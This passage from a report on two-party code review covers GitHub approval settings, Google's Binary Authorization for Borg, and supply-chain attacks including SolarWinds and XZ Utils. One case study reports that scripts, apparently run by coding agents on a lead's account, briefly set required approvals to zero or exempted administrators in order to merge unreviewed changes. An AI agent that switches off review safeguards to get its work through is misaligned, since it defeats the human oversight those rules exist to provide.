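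Sharma and Kancherla found a similar gap in 60 popular GitHub repositories between April 2020 and December 2024. A third of all commits had valid signatures, but the share fell to 9.65% after the researchers removed commits made by bots or through GitHub's website. In the database project Redis, this filtering left one validly signed commit out of 2,784. Security projects had the highest rate (28.35%), and machine-learning projects, including PyTorch and TensorFlow, had the lowest (2.55%). The study covered only main branches, so it missed signatures that squash merges had discarded.

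Difficulty of use may explain part of this. Sharma and Kancherla tried the common tools and found that signing from the command line required generating a key pair, exporting the public key and configuring Git. GitHub Desktop did not help with this setup. GitKraken, a commercial client, made it easy for PGP keys but not for SSH keys. Checking other people's signatures locally was also tedious, because users first had to import each signer's public key. The researchers did not survey developers, so their other explanations, such as lack of awareness, remain untested.

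### What each signature establishes

SLSA requires that approval cover the final revision and apply to a specific context, such as one branch of one repository. The table compares the three signatures that a reviewed change might carry, using gittuf's format as the example of a signed approval.

| | Author signature | Platform merge signature | Signed approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it proves | The holder of a key made this exact commit | The platform made this exact commit | The holder of a key agreed to these files on this branch |
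| Evidence of a second person's agreement | None | None, unless the verifier trusts the platform to enforce review | Yes, if author and reviewer are different people |
| After a squash merge | Stays on the original commits, outside `main` | Appears on the new commit | Still matches if the resulting files are the same |
| Evidence that the branch should point here | None | None | Only together with a signed log of branch changes |
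| What the verifier must trust | The list of keys and their owners | The platform, its administrators and its signing key | The list of keys, the review policy and the people who can change it |

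## Required approvals on code hosting platforms, from 2015

Few teams sign their approvals, and most that enforce two-party review rely on the hosting platform instead. GitHub introduced protected branches in 2015, at first to block destructive changes and require tests to pass. It later added required approvals, and has since closed several gaps that let one person meet the requirement alone.

### How the platform decides on a merge

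When someone tries to update a protected branch, GitHub's decision has this form:

allow(*u*, *m*) = (*u* is exempt) or (*m* satisfies rule 1 and rule 2 and ... rule *n*)

Here *u* is the account making the update and *m* is the proposed merge. Because "and" joins the rules, adding one can only make a merge harder. An exempt account can ignore all the rules, because the exemption is joined to the whole set by "or".

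GitHub has two systems for setting these rules. In the older one, branch protection, only one rule can apply to a branch at a time, and GitHub's *About protected branches* warns that it can be hard to know which one applies when several match. Branch protection's successor is the ruleset, which GitHub's *About rulesets* defines as a named list of rules for one or more repositories. Several rulesets can cover the same branch, and a merge has to satisfy them all. Both systems are free for public repositories, but private ones need a paid plan.

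### Whose approval counts

An administrator chooses how many approvals a pull request needs. Only approvals from accounts with write access count, and according to GitHub's *Approving a pull request with required reviews*, authors cannot approve their own pull requests. A reviewer can also request changes, which blocks the merge until that reviewer approves. If the reviewer is unavailable, anyone with write access can dismiss the review, unless the administrator has restricted dismissals to certain people.

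Teams can require more suitable reviewers for sensitive files. A code owners file assigns parts of the repository to people or teams, and a pull request that changes those parts needs an owner's approval. GitHub's *Available rules for rulesets* explains that when there are several owners, approval from any one of them is enough. A separate ruleset rule can require a set number of approvals, up to ten, from a named team when certain files change.

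### Code that changes after approval

In the earlier example, an author replaced 30 with 43,200 after a colleague had approved the pull request. A setting that dismisses stale approvals prevents this. GitHub stores the set of changes the reviewer approved and cancels the approval if that set changes. OpenSSF's *Default Branch Should Require New Code Changes After Approval To Be Re-Approved* recommends the setting for a repository's default branch.

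Dismissing approvals makes extra work for reviewers. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) studied 12 weeks of merges at a financial software startup with three engineers. During the last three weeks, GitHub dismissed 106 approvals on 84 of 332 pull requests. In 29 cases, the only cause was that someone had updated the branch from `main`. One engineer described re-approving an unchanged diff as "close to zero effort". Frequent dismissals can therefore train reviewers to approve without looking.

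Dismissal also leaves a gap. GitHub treats whoever opened a pull request as its author, but other people with write access can add commits to it. Someone who adds the last commit to a colleague's pull request can therefore approve it, and that approval counts even if nobody else has seen the new code. In October 2022, GitHub closed this gap with a rule that someone other than the last person to push must approve the most recent push (GitHub, 2022).

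GitHub describes the newer rule as a compromise for pull requests with many reviewers, because it leaves older approvals in place. If a team requires two approvals, one may apply to an earlier version of the code. A team that wants every approval to cover the final version needs both settings.

Three further gaps concerned the link between an approval and the code that reached the branch. GitHub (2023) closed them in June of that year:

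- **Merges made by hand.** A user could create the merge commit on their own computer and push it. GitHub checked that it had the right parent commits but not that its contents matched the reviewed changes. It now rejects a merge whose contents differ from the one it would have generated.
- **A changed starting point.** An approval could survive a change in the merge base, the latest commit that the two branches share. GitHub now dismisses the approval if the new base introduces changes.
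- **Approvals added together.** If several pull requests pointed to the same commit and targeted the same branch, GitHub combined their approvals. The branch could then accept a merge even though no single pull request had enough. Each approval now counts only for the pull request where the reviewer gave it.

The first two protections work only if the team has turned on dismissal of stale approvals or the rule on the most recent push.

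### Automation as the second person

GitHub counts approvals by account, so for a time a developer's own automation could act as the reviewer. GitHub Actions, the platform's pipeline service, runs workflows under its own identity. Omer Gil and colleagues at the startup Cider Security found that a workflow could approve a pull request and that GitHub counted this toward the required number of approvals. The Daily Swig's *Uncheck risky setting option offered* reported that an attacker needed only one compromised account, and that organisations that had never used Actions were also exposed because GitHub installed it by default. GitHub paid the researchers a bounty and, because a fix would take time, let them publish in October 2021.

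In January 2022, GitHub added a setting that stops Actions from approving pull requests. It left these approvals enabled by default to avoid breaking existing workflows, so organisations stayed exposed until an administrator disabled them. GitHub (2022) extended the setting in May to stop Actions from creating pull requests as well, so that developers could not have a workflow propose their change and then approve it themselves. OpenSSF rates letting workflows approve pull requests as a high-severity problem.

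The setting covers only the built-in Actions identity. A bot with its own account and write access can still supply an approval, and AI reviewers have since made this problem more common. If a repository requires approval from a code owner and lists only people as owners, a bot's approval is not enough.

### Checks, force pushes and deletions

A required check is an automated test that must report a result before a change can be merged. GitHub accepts a result of "skipped" or "neutral" as well as "successful". By default, any person or program with write access can report the result of any check, so a developer could mark a failed test as passed. Administrators can prevent this by accepting the result only from a named app. Even a genuine pass doesn't replace review by a second person, because the author of the change may have written the test.

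A force push replaces a branch's history instead of adding to it, so it can point `main` to commits that nobody approved. GitHub blocks force pushes to protected branches by default. It also blocks deletion, which would let someone recreate the branch from different commits.

Ordinary collaborators on GitHub could once alter a branch protection rule that only administrators were supposed to edit. If they renamed a protected branch other than the repository's default branch, the rule changed to match the new name. GitHub's *Restrict renaming protected branches to admins* announced the fix in December 2021.

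### Exemptions

By default, GitHub's branch protection does not apply to administrators. A separate setting extends it to them and to anyone else whose role includes permission to bypass it. In November 2021, GitHub also began letting administrators exempt specific people and teams from pull request requirements, and gave automated processes as an example use.

That month, GitHub also began letting teams require pull requests without requiring approval. GitHub's *Require pull requests without requiring reviews* explains that some teams wanted pull requests for tracking or testing but did not want to wait for approval. A policy requiring pull requests for every change therefore no longer implies that anyone else approved it, so an auditor also has to check the required number of approvals.

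A GitHub ruleset's bypass list can contain roles, teams and apps. GitHub later added an option that lets people on the list bypass the rules only through a pull request, which leaves a record of the change. Administrators can filter a log for merges that bypassed the rules. On the most expensive plan, they can see who changed a ruleset and when.

An app on the bypass list has to enforce the rules itself. Mergify, for example, asks customers to exempt its merge software from their rulesets. It reads the rules, converts them into its own conditions and tells customers to find substitutes for any it does not support. According to Mergify's *Merge protections honor GitHub's "require approval of most recent push"* (2026), it did not add a condition for that rule automatically until June 2026. Before then, companies that had exempted Mergify could not assume that its merges followed the rule.

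The table lists the settings with the one-person route that each closes.

| Setting | One-person route it closes | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Required number of approvals | An author merges without asking anyone | One person may have two accounts, or may approve a bot's proposal alone |
| Code owner approval | Someone unfamiliar with a sensitive file approves a change to it | Any one owner is enough, and some files may have no owner |
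| Dismissal of stale approvals | An author changes the code after approval | Someone can add code to a colleague's pull request and approve it |
| Approval of the most recent push | The last person to add code also approves it | Older approvals may apply to earlier code |
| No approvals from Actions | An author's own workflow approves the change | Other bots with write access can approve |
| Required checks from a named app | Someone reports a false test result | A skipped check counts as a pass |
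| Force-push and deletion bans | Someone replaces the reviewed history | Exempt accounts can still do so |
| Application to administrators | An administrator merges an unapproved change | The administrator can first switch the rule off |
| Empty bypass list | An exempt person or app merges alone | Anyone who can edit the list can add an account |

### A five-person team

Suppose the login company has five engineers. Ana owns the company's GitHub organisation, Ben administers the repository, and Chloe, Dev and Emil have write access. They protect `main` with a ruleset that:

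- requires one approval, dismisses stale approvals and applies the rule on the most recent push
- requires a code owner's approval for workflows and for the code owners file
- requires a passing test, reported by the company's test app
- blocks force pushes and deletions
- exempts only a release app, which writes the new version number to `main`

Ana has also stopped Actions from creating or approving pull requests. A separate bot proposes updates to the program's external libraries. This configuration is stricter than most projects', but every identity in the next table can still, on its own, get some kind of change onto `main`.

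| Identity | What it can do alone | What closes the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Chloe, Dev or Emil | Approve a library update that the bot proposed | Require two approvals for the files that list libraries |
| Release app | Push any change, as can anyone who controls the app's code or key | Remove the exemption and record versions as tags, outside `main` |
| Ben | Suspend the ruleset, merge and restore it | Move the ruleset to the organisation level, where Ben cannot edit it |
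| Ana | Suspend the ruleset at either level | Arrange for two people to control the owner account |

The first fix means that three people must agree when an engineer edits the list of libraries, which a team of five can probably tolerate. After the first three fixes, only Ana can still merge alone. Because GitHub lets one person change a ruleset, the team has to solve this outside the platform. For example, Ana could hold the owner account's password while Ben holds its hardware security key. A log that neither can edit would only show afterwards that someone had suspended the ruleset.

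At the startup that Manji studied, the technical lead's account could approve and merge changes and edit the protection rules. Coding agents also used that account. On September 29, 2026, a script set the required number of approvals to zero, merged one pull request and restored the number ten seconds later. Over the next two days, during an emergency security repair, scripts repeatedly lifted the rule for administrators before a merge and restored it afterwards. Of the 59 merges that week, excluding those from a dependency bot, only 41 had both an approval and a passing test for the final version.

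From October 3 the team left enforcement on, and all 263 such merges to `main` over the next two weeks met both conditions. The platform evidently applies its rules reliably while they are on. It was harder to establish when they had been off, because the company's plan did not include API access to GitHub's audit log. Manji had to reconstruct the earlier settings from the team's change log and saved records of the agents' commands.

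### GitLab and Gerrit

GitLab calls pull requests merge requests, and only its paid plans can require approvals. One option stops the person who opened a merge request from approving it, and another stops anyone who added commits to it. GitLab also has separate lists of who may merge into a protected branch and who may push to it directly. Anyone on the push list can skip the merge request and its approvals, so a team that wants two-party review should leave that list empty.

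Gerrit, a review system that Google developed for Android, holds each proposed commit for review before it enters the target branch. Reviewers vote on it, typically from −2 to +2, and a project usually requires at least one +2 and no −2. Each revised version is a new "patch set", and the project decides which votes carry over to it. A +2 from the author may count unless the project excludes it, so Gerrit does not automatically enforce two-party review.

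Reviews seem to be more common on Gerrit than on GitHub. *Test Code Review in the Era of GitHub Actions* (2026) reanalysed an earlier study's data and found about 17 reviews per 100 modified files in Gerrit projects, compared with 5 in GitHub projects. Unrecorded reviews may explain part of the difference, since GitHub reviewers who are satisfied with the code often leave no comment.

### How many projects enforce review

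Most evidence on adoption comes from Scorecard, a free tool from the Open Source Security Foundation that rates public repositories from 0 to 10 on a series of security practices. Two of its checks matter here. The branch protection check has five tiers:

1. protection is on and blocks force pushes and deletion
2. at least one reviewer must approve
3. automated checks must pass
4. a second reviewer must approve
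5. new commits cancel old approvals

A project must complete one tier before it earns points for the next, so a score above zero may mean only that the branch blocks force pushes and deletion. The broader code review check gives credit for a required approval, but otherwise looks for signs of review in the latest 30 commits, such as a merge by someone other than the committer. A project can therefore score well without enforcing review.

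*OpenSSF Scorecard* (Zahan, Kanakiya and colleagues, 2022) examined 832,422 packages from npm, the main JavaScript registry, and 191,483 from PyPI, its Python equivalent. About 10% of the packages in each registry had any branch protection, so at most that share could have been using it to enforce approvals. Signs of code review were more common, at 30% for npm and 34% for PyPI. Many of the packages without such signs may have had only one maintainer, and so no second reviewer.

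*Evaluating Software Supply Chain Security in Research Software* (Hegewald and Beyer, 2025) gives a more direct figure. Of 3,248 research software repositories, most of them peer-reviewed, 27% blocked force pushes and deletion, but only 15.1% required at least one approval. Almost 70% scored zero on branch protection. *Operationalizing Research Software for Supply Chain Security* (2026) found a median overall score of 2.9 for 5,937 research repositories, compared with 3.9 for Apache Software Foundation repositories. It attributes the gap partly to research repositories using branch protection and code review less often or less consistently.

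Code owners are also uncommon. *Automated Code Review Assignments* (2025) found a code owners file in about 7% of GitHub's most popular repositories, where it mainly covered sensitive files such as build workflows and dependency lists. In those repositories, owners took part in only a moderate share of the pull requests that touched their files.

These figures describe public projects and are weak evidence about companies' private repositories. Without an administrator's access, Scorecard ignores settings that only administrators can see, so an outside scan may not show whether a project's administrators are exempt from the approval requirement. The 15.1% is best read as the share of projects that require approval for ordinary contributors' changes.

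### Review and vulnerability counts

*Do Software Security Practices Yield Fewer Vulnerabilities?* (Zahan, Shohan and colleagues, 2022) found that, among 2,422 npm and PyPI packages, each additional point in the overall Scorecard score was associated with about 0.5 more reported vulnerabilities. The score explained only 4% of the variation. Popularity could account for the result, because more people look for flaws in widely used packages, and the study did not control for it. The sample also excluded packages with no reported vulnerabilities.

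*Prioritizing Security Practice Adoption* (Zahan and Williams, 2025), a larger study, covered 146,951 npm repositories and compared projects of similar age, size, popularity, activity and number of dependencies. This time, projects with higher overall Scorecard scores tended to have fewer open vulnerabilities. This may be partly because the overall score includes a check for known vulnerabilities.

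The results for individual practices avoid that problem. Projects with stronger branch protection had fewer open vulnerabilities, but those with more code review had more. Zahan and Williams suggest that reviewers find flaws that would otherwise go unnoticed. This is plausible, but the researchers measured each project only once, so they cannot tell whether the reviews or the vulnerabilities came first. Projects that review their code may also differ in ways the researchers did not measure, such as resources or developer skill.

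Vulnerability counts are a poor test of two-party review as a security rule. They mostly reflect accidental mistakes, including mistakes in outside libraries that a project has not updated. A malicious change that one person got past review might never appear in a vulnerability database. A better test would count the unapproved changes that reached a protected branch. Manji did this for a single company, but none of the Scorecard studies did.

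## Binary Authorization for Borg, Google's check at deployment

Required approvals protect a branch, but someone with access to production may be able to run a program that never came from that branch. Google addresses this with Binary Authorization for Borg, an admission check that blocks a program from starting unless it meets a policy. Borg assigns Google's programs to machines. Google's December 2019 white paper on the check gives four examples of what a policy could test: whether the program came from checked-in code, whether the build was verifiable, whether the code had passed its tests, and whether the code was intended for this deployment.

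Most of what outsiders know about the check comes from Google. Its documents explain the design but give no failure rates, such as how often the check admits a program it should have refused. They are also vague about coverage. Google wrote in June 2024 that "the majority" of its production workloads run programs and configurations verifiably built from peer-reviewed code. Google starts more than 4 billion containers a week, according to Lees and Chuvakin (2025) in *How Google Does It*.

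### From a reviewed change to a running job

The current description from Google, last updated in May 2024, has four steps:

1. Most source code is in one central repository, where at least one engineer other than the author must approve each change.
2. A build system, isolated from the employees who request builds, compiles the code. It signs provenance that lists the sources, dependencies, build parameters and hashes of the resulting files.
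3. The program goes into a container image, which Borg runs as a "job". The job's configuration names the image and sets its command-line flags, the options that a program receives when it starts.
4. Each job runs under a service identity and receives cryptographic credentials to prove it. Other services use this identity to decide what data the job may have.

Only the employees responsible for a service can deploy jobs under its identity. The check applies to them too.

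### An admission decision

Suppose the login company used this system, and its program read the session length from a flag. An engineer authorized to deploy the service takes the image already in production, changes only the flag, from 30 to 43,200, and submits the job.

1. The job reaches Borg Prime, Borg's central controller, which also issues the certificates that jobs use to prove their identity.
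2. Borg Prime sends the job to the check, which looks up the policy for the login service's identity.
3. The check examines the image's provenance. Spradlin and colleagues divide this into three tests: the signature must be genuine, the hash in the provenance must match the image, and the contents must satisfy the policy. The image passes all three.
4. The check examines the configuration. The policy accepts only reviewed configuration from the repository, and the value 43,200 exists only in the engineer's request.
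5. Borg Prime withholds the certificate, and the job does not start.

If the engineer adds the new value to the repository and a colleague approves it, the job can start. A check of the image alone would have allowed the first request, because the image had not changed.

### The service-specific policy

Every service on Borg must have its own policy. By default, Google requires:

- **Auditable code.** Provenance links the image to human-readable source code, which Google keeps for at least 18 months.
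- **Submitted code.** The build used code from a specified place in the repository.
- **Submitted configuration.** Flags and other settings went through the same review and submission process as code.

The default policy relies on the repository to enforce review. Google writes that submission "generally implies" that someone has reviewed the code, so the guarantee that merged code was approved depends on the repository's rules. When engineers import an open-source update, Google verifies that the import is appropriate, but it often lacks the same review controls for every change the outside developers made.

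A policy change is a code change, so it needs review. An engineer acting alone therefore can't loosen the login service's policy, deploy an unreviewed program and then restore the policy, as an administrator can with a GitHub ruleset.

The check has a deploy-time enforcement mode, which blocks jobs that violate the policy, and a continuous verification mode, which monitors jobs that have already started. At least once a day, a program compares these jobs with the latest policies and notifies their owners of any violations. This catches jobs that started before a policy became stricter, but the owners still have to fix the problem.

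Services without sensitive data may have weaker policies, which can require only auditable code or turn the check off. Other services need an approved exception to have a weaker policy, and Google describes these exceptions as rare. Google also uses alternative controls for some iterative machine-learning development, where it finds human review before deployment a poor fit. Programs with neither the check nor a sandbox, which restricts what a program can do, run on separate development machines.

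In an emergency, a developer can override the check by submitting a justification. Doing so alerts Google's central security team and the service's owners, and logs a snapshot of the code. For the services most critical to its security, Google requires another person to approve even emergency access.

### Why the check is tied to identity

Binary Authorization for Borg controls who can act as the login service and read its users' data, which an attacker is likely to want to do, whereas a branch rule controls only one way of changing one branch. An image built on a laptop, from an unprotected branch or from another repository would fail the check, so the company does not have to anticipate every way of producing an unreviewed image. In its 2019 announcement, Google described this as a move from trusting an identity, along with all its privileged human users, to trusting a specific piece of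 reviewed code.

Tying the policy to identity also lets the same program run under different rules. A test copy with invented users can have a loose policy, while the copy that handles real accounts has a strict one. This distinction would be hard to make at build time, because the builder may not have information about where the program will run or what data it will access.

The protection is only useful if people can't get the data another way. Google identifies administrative access as the other main route into its production services. Members of a production role can read or delete the role's data and run code with its authority. Someone with command-line access to a production machine could also alter a program after it had passed the check.

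Google therefore limits administrative access separately. Under its strictest controls, staff have no permanent membership in production roles. They request temporary membership, which typically lasts less than a day and requires another person's approval. Most staff also have no direct command-line access to production machines. They send commands through a program that runs only permitted operations and requires a second person's approval for risky ones.

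The check was easier to adopt at Google because most teams already used the same repository, review process, and build and deployment systems. A company with dozens of repositories and build tools would have to decide for each one what counts as submitted code and trustworthy provenance. Lees and Chuvakin call it a huge challenge to enforce such rules across teams with different tools, and recommend that one central team control the path to production.

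The people who run the check must also be trustworthy. Anyone who controlled Borg Prime could issue a certificate to an unreviewed job, and anyone who controlled the build system's signing key could forge provenance. Google says that strict automated requirements and additional manual controls protect the systems that enforce the check, but does not describe them in detail. Google also makes one deliberate exception to the rule against acting alone. If staff are locked out of the infrastructure, one person can get command-line access with keys that Google stores offline on tamper-resistant hardware. Google logs the whole session, but logging does not prevent an unapproved change.

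### Lessons from operating the check

Google's first design stored provenance in a database, where the check looked it up by the file's hash. Many builds can produce identical files, so one hash could have many records. Spradlin and colleagues report that the empty file alone had millions, which the check had to search for one that satisfied the policy. Some searches exceeded the 100-millisecond target by several orders of magnitude. When a search failed, the engineer might learn only that none of 497,129 records met the policy. Spradlin and colleagues recommend sending the provenance with the artifact instead. They also recommend only one policy per deployment, so that nobody has to work out whether a job must satisfy all of several policies or just one.

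Google introduced the check in a dry-run mode, which recorded violations without blocking them. According to Lees and Chuvakin, this avoided disrupting production, but the operations team spent more time fixing problems than preventing them. For new projects, Google now typically monitors only briefly, to confirm that the rules are correct, before it starts blocking violations.

Google staff used to do many Sarbanes-Oxley verifications by hand, with help from an internal tool. The check automated these, which Google says let its compliance team cover more services. An auditor would still need to examine the policies, exceptions and overrides, because the check does not block jobs that they exempt.

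### Versions for other companies

Google Cloud sells a related product called Binary Authorization. Google Cloud's *Deploy only what you trust* describes it as based on Google's internal technology. The product works with several platforms, including Google's hosted version of Kubernetes, an open-source system that, like Borg, runs containers across many machines. Kubernetes starts containers in groups called Pods, and an admission controller can inspect each request before a Pod starts.

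A Google Cloud customer can require every image to have signatures, called attestations, from chosen people or programs. Each signed record contains only the image's location and hash, so the customer has to decide what an attestation means. Google Cloud also offers a ready-made rule that admits only images built by its build service, Cloud Build.

An image can satisfy that rule even if nobody reviewed its source. The sample setup in Google Cloud's *Use the SLSA check* builds every branch of a repository. If the login company copied it, an unreviewed branch could produce an image with a valid Cloud Build signature. To prevent this, the company could require a second signature from a trusted program that signs an image only after confirming that its source came from the protected branch and had the necessary approvals.

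Google Cloud's continuous validation feature can also examine provenance directly, including the builder and the source repository. According to Google Cloud's *Continuous validation overview*, it checks running Pods at least every 24 hours and logs violations. It can't block an image or stop a Pod.

Spradlin and colleagues explain why provenance is easier to use than bare signatures. If a company with 50 services wanted each one to run only code from its own repository, signatures alone would require 50 keys, and the pipeline would have to choose the right one every time. With provenance, the builder can use a single key and record the repository, and each service's policy can specify which repository to accept.

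Block, a financial technology company, built its own admission check for Kubernetes, partly to meet Sarbanes-Oxley requirements. The check, described in Block's *Kube-Policies BinauthZ* (2026), finds every image in a Pod, fetches its signature, verifies it with the key assigned to that image's registry, and passes the signed build details to a policy. Block notes that a signature proves only that a trusted key signed the image. To establish that an image came from an approved pipeline or a "dual-approved branch", the policy must also examine the build details. One of Block's tests confirms that the check rejects an image with a trusted signature if its build details list the wrong build system.

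Block's sample build details include the repository, commit and branch, but no reviewers. A policy that accepts only builds from `main` therefore relies on the hosting platform having enforced review when the code was merged. The policy would not detect that an administrator had briefly suspended the approval rule.

Other Kubernetes checks also vary in what they require. GitHub's default policy rejects images that did not originate in the customer's GitHub organisation, but only in parts of the cluster where an administrator has turned it on. GitHub's *Enforce admission policies with artifact attestations in Kubernetes using OPA Gatekeeper* (2025) announced a preview of a more flexible option, which can require any custom attestation. A company could use it to require evidence of review, provided that evidence came from a trustworthy source. Kyverno, an open-source policy tool, can refuse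 images that are unsigned or signed with the wrong key. Teleport's *Sigstore Workload Attestation* describes a commercial product closer to Google's design, because it can restrict a service identity, and the resources that identity protects, to signed images.

| Check | What it requires | When this is evidence of two-party review |
|---|---|---|
| Google's internal check, default policy | Submitted code and configuration, with verifiable provenance | If the repository enforced review |
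| Google Cloud's Cloud Build rule | Cloud Build's signature | Only if Cloud Build accepts nothing but reviewed code |
| Block's check, with a rule for `main` | A trusted signature and build details that name `main` | If the platform enforced review on `main` |
| GitHub's default policy | Origin in the customer's organisation | Only if every build in the organisation uses reviewed code |
| Kyverno's signature rule | A signature from a specified key | Only if that key signs nothing but reviewed builds |

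Signing an image doesn't protect against unreviewed command-line flags in Kubernetes either, because engineers can set flags in the Pod's configuration without changing the image or its signature. A company therefore has to require reviewed configuration files as well as signed images for deployment.

A company also has to decide what happens when the check is unavailable. Google's hosted Kubernetes runs the image and logs the event, according to Google Cloud's *View audit logs for GKE*. This keeps services available but lets an unverified image run during an outage. Block generally refuses the Pod if its check cannot finish within ten seconds, so a fault in the check can hold up legitimate deployments.

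## Compromises that went round source review, 2018 to 2024

An admission check depends on the repository and build system behind it. Between 2018 and 2024, attackers exploited weaknesses in these earlier steps to put harmful code into official software or its source. Four well-documented cases involve the programming language PHP, the software company SolarWinds, the JavaScript package event-stream, and XZ Utils, a set of compression tools for Linux. Most of the harmful code never reached a step that required a second person's approval.

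### PHP: a password was enough

PHP's developers kept the language's source code on their own server. On March 28, 2021, two commits appeared there under the names of Rasmus Lerdorf, who created PHP, and Nikita Popov, one of its main developers. The commit messages described typo fixes, but the code would have let a visitor run commands on any website that used it. PHP.Watch's *Update to recent git.php.net incident* (2021) notes that the attacker made little effort to disguise the backdoor. The commits were on a branch due for release at the end of the year, and Popov and another developer reverted them before any release included them.

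Working out how the attacker had got in took longer. Popov first revoked Lerdorf's access, although anyone able to push to the repository could have used Lerdorf's name. The next day, Popov's *Changes to Git commit workflow* (2021) attributed the pushes to a break-in at the server, because the usual access system had no record of either one. Popov withdrew this explanation a week later, after learning that the server also accepted pushes over the web from anyone with a valid username and password. The web logs showed that the attacker had used this route. The passwords may have leaked from an outdated machine that managed PHP's accounts, but Popov had no direct evidence of this.

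The PHP project had assumed that anyone who could log in was a trusted developer, and let them push code without anyone else's approval. It moved its source to GitHub and required two-factor authentication, which makes a stolen password much less useful. But this does not stop a malicious developer from pushing alone. Requiring another developer's approval would stop both the malicious developer and the password thief, as long as the rule covers every way of changing code on the server.

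### SolarWinds: the source changed during the build

SolarWinds sells Orion, a program that companies and government agencies use to manage their networks. In December 2020 the security firm FireEye found a backdoor in Orion's official updates while investigating a break-in to its own systems. As many as 18,000 customers had received the updates, according to Vumetric's *Sunspot malware used to insert backdoor into SolarWinds product* (2021). SecurityWeek reported that only a few hundred received further malware, so the attackers apparently wanted access to far fewer customers than the updates reached.

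Krebs on Security (2021) reported that an October 2019 update to SolarWinds' Orion software contained the attackers' test code, and that they had begun inserting the backdoor by February 2020. SolarWinds signed the altered updates and distributed them as usual, so a customer who checked the signature would have found it valid. SC Media reported that two customers had contacted SolarWinds with support questions that in hindsight appear related to the attack.

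CrowdStrike's *SUNSPOT*, an analysis by one of the firms that investigated, explains why SolarWinds' developers did not notice the backdoor. When a build of Orion started, malware on the build server replaced a single source file with a version containing the backdoor, then restored the original after the build finished. It replaced the file only if the original was the version it expected, probably because a failed build would have led developers to investigate.

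Even if two or more people had approved every line in SolarWinds' repository, the artifact would not have matched the approved source. Provenance from the compromised build server might not have revealed the mismatch, since it could have listed the correct commit for an artifact that contained different code.

SolarWinds trusted its build server to compile the files it was given. An independent rebuild could have exposed the file substitution. A company can also create a fresh, isolated machine for each build, so that malware cannot remain on the server between builds. SLSA, first published in 2021, was partly a response to this attack. Other attackers have since interfered with builds through workflow files.

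### event-stream: a stranger took over the package

Dominic Tarr wrote event-stream, a small package for handling streams of data, and stopped using it years before the attack. It still had about two million downloads a week, according to *A Systematic Analysis of the Event-Stream Incident* (Arvanitis, Ntousakis and colleagues, 2022). Tarr had more than 400 packages on npm and had mostly been ignoring this one. In Changelog's *The insider perspective on the event-stream compromise*, Tarr recalled that the first person to offer help was a stranger, who proposed spending a few hours a week maintaining it. Tarr gave the stranger the right to publish new versions. In *statement on event-stream compromise* (dominictarr, 2018), posted after the attack, Tarr described sharing publishing rights in this way as common practice and said that maintainers "get literally nothing from maintaining a popular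 package."

The new maintainer of event-stream made several harmless changes. On September 9, 2018, they added the package flatmap-stream as a dependency and allowed event-stream to use any version of it within a range. A version released on October 5 fell within that range and contained malicious code. Many projects also accepted new versions of event-stream automatically, so they received the malicious code without anyone deciding to install it.

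The code was designed to steal from users of the Bitcoin wallet Copay who held more than 100 Bitcoin or 1,000 Bitcoin Cash. Tarr believed the attack had failed completely. However, npm's *Details about the event-stream incident* (2018) reports that Copay first said no public release was affected, then confirmed that versions 5.0.2 to 5.1.0 contained the malicious code.

The first symptom was a warning about an outdated function, which a developer noticed on October 29 in another program that used event-stream. The malicious code had called that function. On November 20 a second developer traced the warning to a suspected attack, and npm removed the packages on November 26. Tarr could not remove them sooner because he had given up access to event-stream while clearing out old projects.

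Reviewing event-stream's source would probably not have prevented the compromise. A reviewer on September 9 would have seen a new dependency that was still harmless. The malicious code arrived almost four weeks later, without any further change to event-stream's repository.

A company can close this gap by pinning each dependency to an exact version and hash and requiring approval to change either. The reviewer may still see only a new version number, though. Arvanitis and colleagues think pinning might have delayed the attack but probably would not have stopped it, because Copay's developers could have chosen to update.

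Tarr suggested rebuilding every dependency from its public source and comparing the result with the installed copy. This would have exposed the compromised version, because the attacker had put the malicious code only in a compressed file published on npm. Tarr conceded that the attacker could have put it in the public source instead, and that perhaps nobody would have noticed.

The handover also changed the software's controls, and Tarr could make that change alone. Requiring a second owner to approve new publishers would address this for a company's packages, but it would not have worked for event-stream, which had no active second owner.

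### XZ Utils: the release differed from the repository

XZ Utils is part of most Linux systems. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) reports that nearly 30,000 Debian and Ubuntu packages used it. In October 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan began sending small, useful patches to Lasse Collin, who had maintained the project for years as an unpaid hobby.

*Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) describes how other accounts, probably fake, complained during 2022 that Collin was too slow and should hand over the project. Collin replied that long-term mental health problems had limited time for it, and gave Tan a larger role. By the end of 2022 Tan could merge changes without Collin, and later took over releases. Przymus and Durieux found in *Wolves in the Repository* (2025) that most of Tan's work was on documentation and translations, which built credibility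 without attracting much scrutiny. Only eight of Tan's commits contained malicious code.

On February 23, 2024, Tan added the main part of the backdoor to the repository, hidden in files that looked like test samples for the compression software. These files did nothing by themselves. The next day, Tan published version 5.6.0 as a release archive, the bundle of source files that Linux distributions download and compile. The archive included an altered build script that extracted the hidden code and added it to the XZ library. Collin's *xz backdoor* (2024) confirms that this script was never in the repository. Release archives often contain generated files that the repository lacks, so the script did not look suspicious.

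On some distributions, the program that handles remote logins loaded the XZ library. The backdoor in that library let anyone with a particular private key run commands on those machines without logging in.

Andres Freund, a database developer at Microsoft, discovered the backdoor because remote logins were using too much processing power. Freund (2024) reported in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* that a failed login took about 0.8 seconds with the altered library and 0.3 seconds without it. When Freund published the findings on March 29, the affected versions had reached mostly pre-release systems, including Debian's testing branch and a beta version of Fedora. Tan had been urging distributions to adopt them.

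Tan's signatures on the archives were genuine, and the distributions had assumed that an archive signed by a maintainer would match the public source. Arch Linux switched to building XZ directly from the repository on the day of the discovery. If every distribution had already done this, Tan would have had to commit the trigger where Collin and others could read it. A project can get a similar benefit by having an isolated build service, instead of a maintainer's computer, produce the archive from a reviewed commit.

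*On the critical path to implant backdoors and the effectiveness of potential mitigation techniques* (Lins, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2024) lists required approvals among the possible defences. These would have covered the test files but not the archive. Approving the test files might also have meant little, because a reviewer could not read their contents and the project's documentation already explained that many such files had no more readable source. A stricter rule would accept test files only with a readable program that generates them. In his review notes on Tukaani, the project's website, Collin anticipates this arrangement for any replacement files.

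How well required approvals work also depends on how a project chooses its maintainers. One of XZ's two maintainers, Tan, was the attacker. If Tan had persuaded Collin to make another fake contributor a maintainer, the two accounts could have approved each other's changes. Lins and colleagues discuss verifying people's identities before making them maintainers, as Debian does through in-person meetings. They note that an attacker could still steal an identity or bribe its owner, and that some maintainers have good reasons to stay anonymous.

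### When a second person did look

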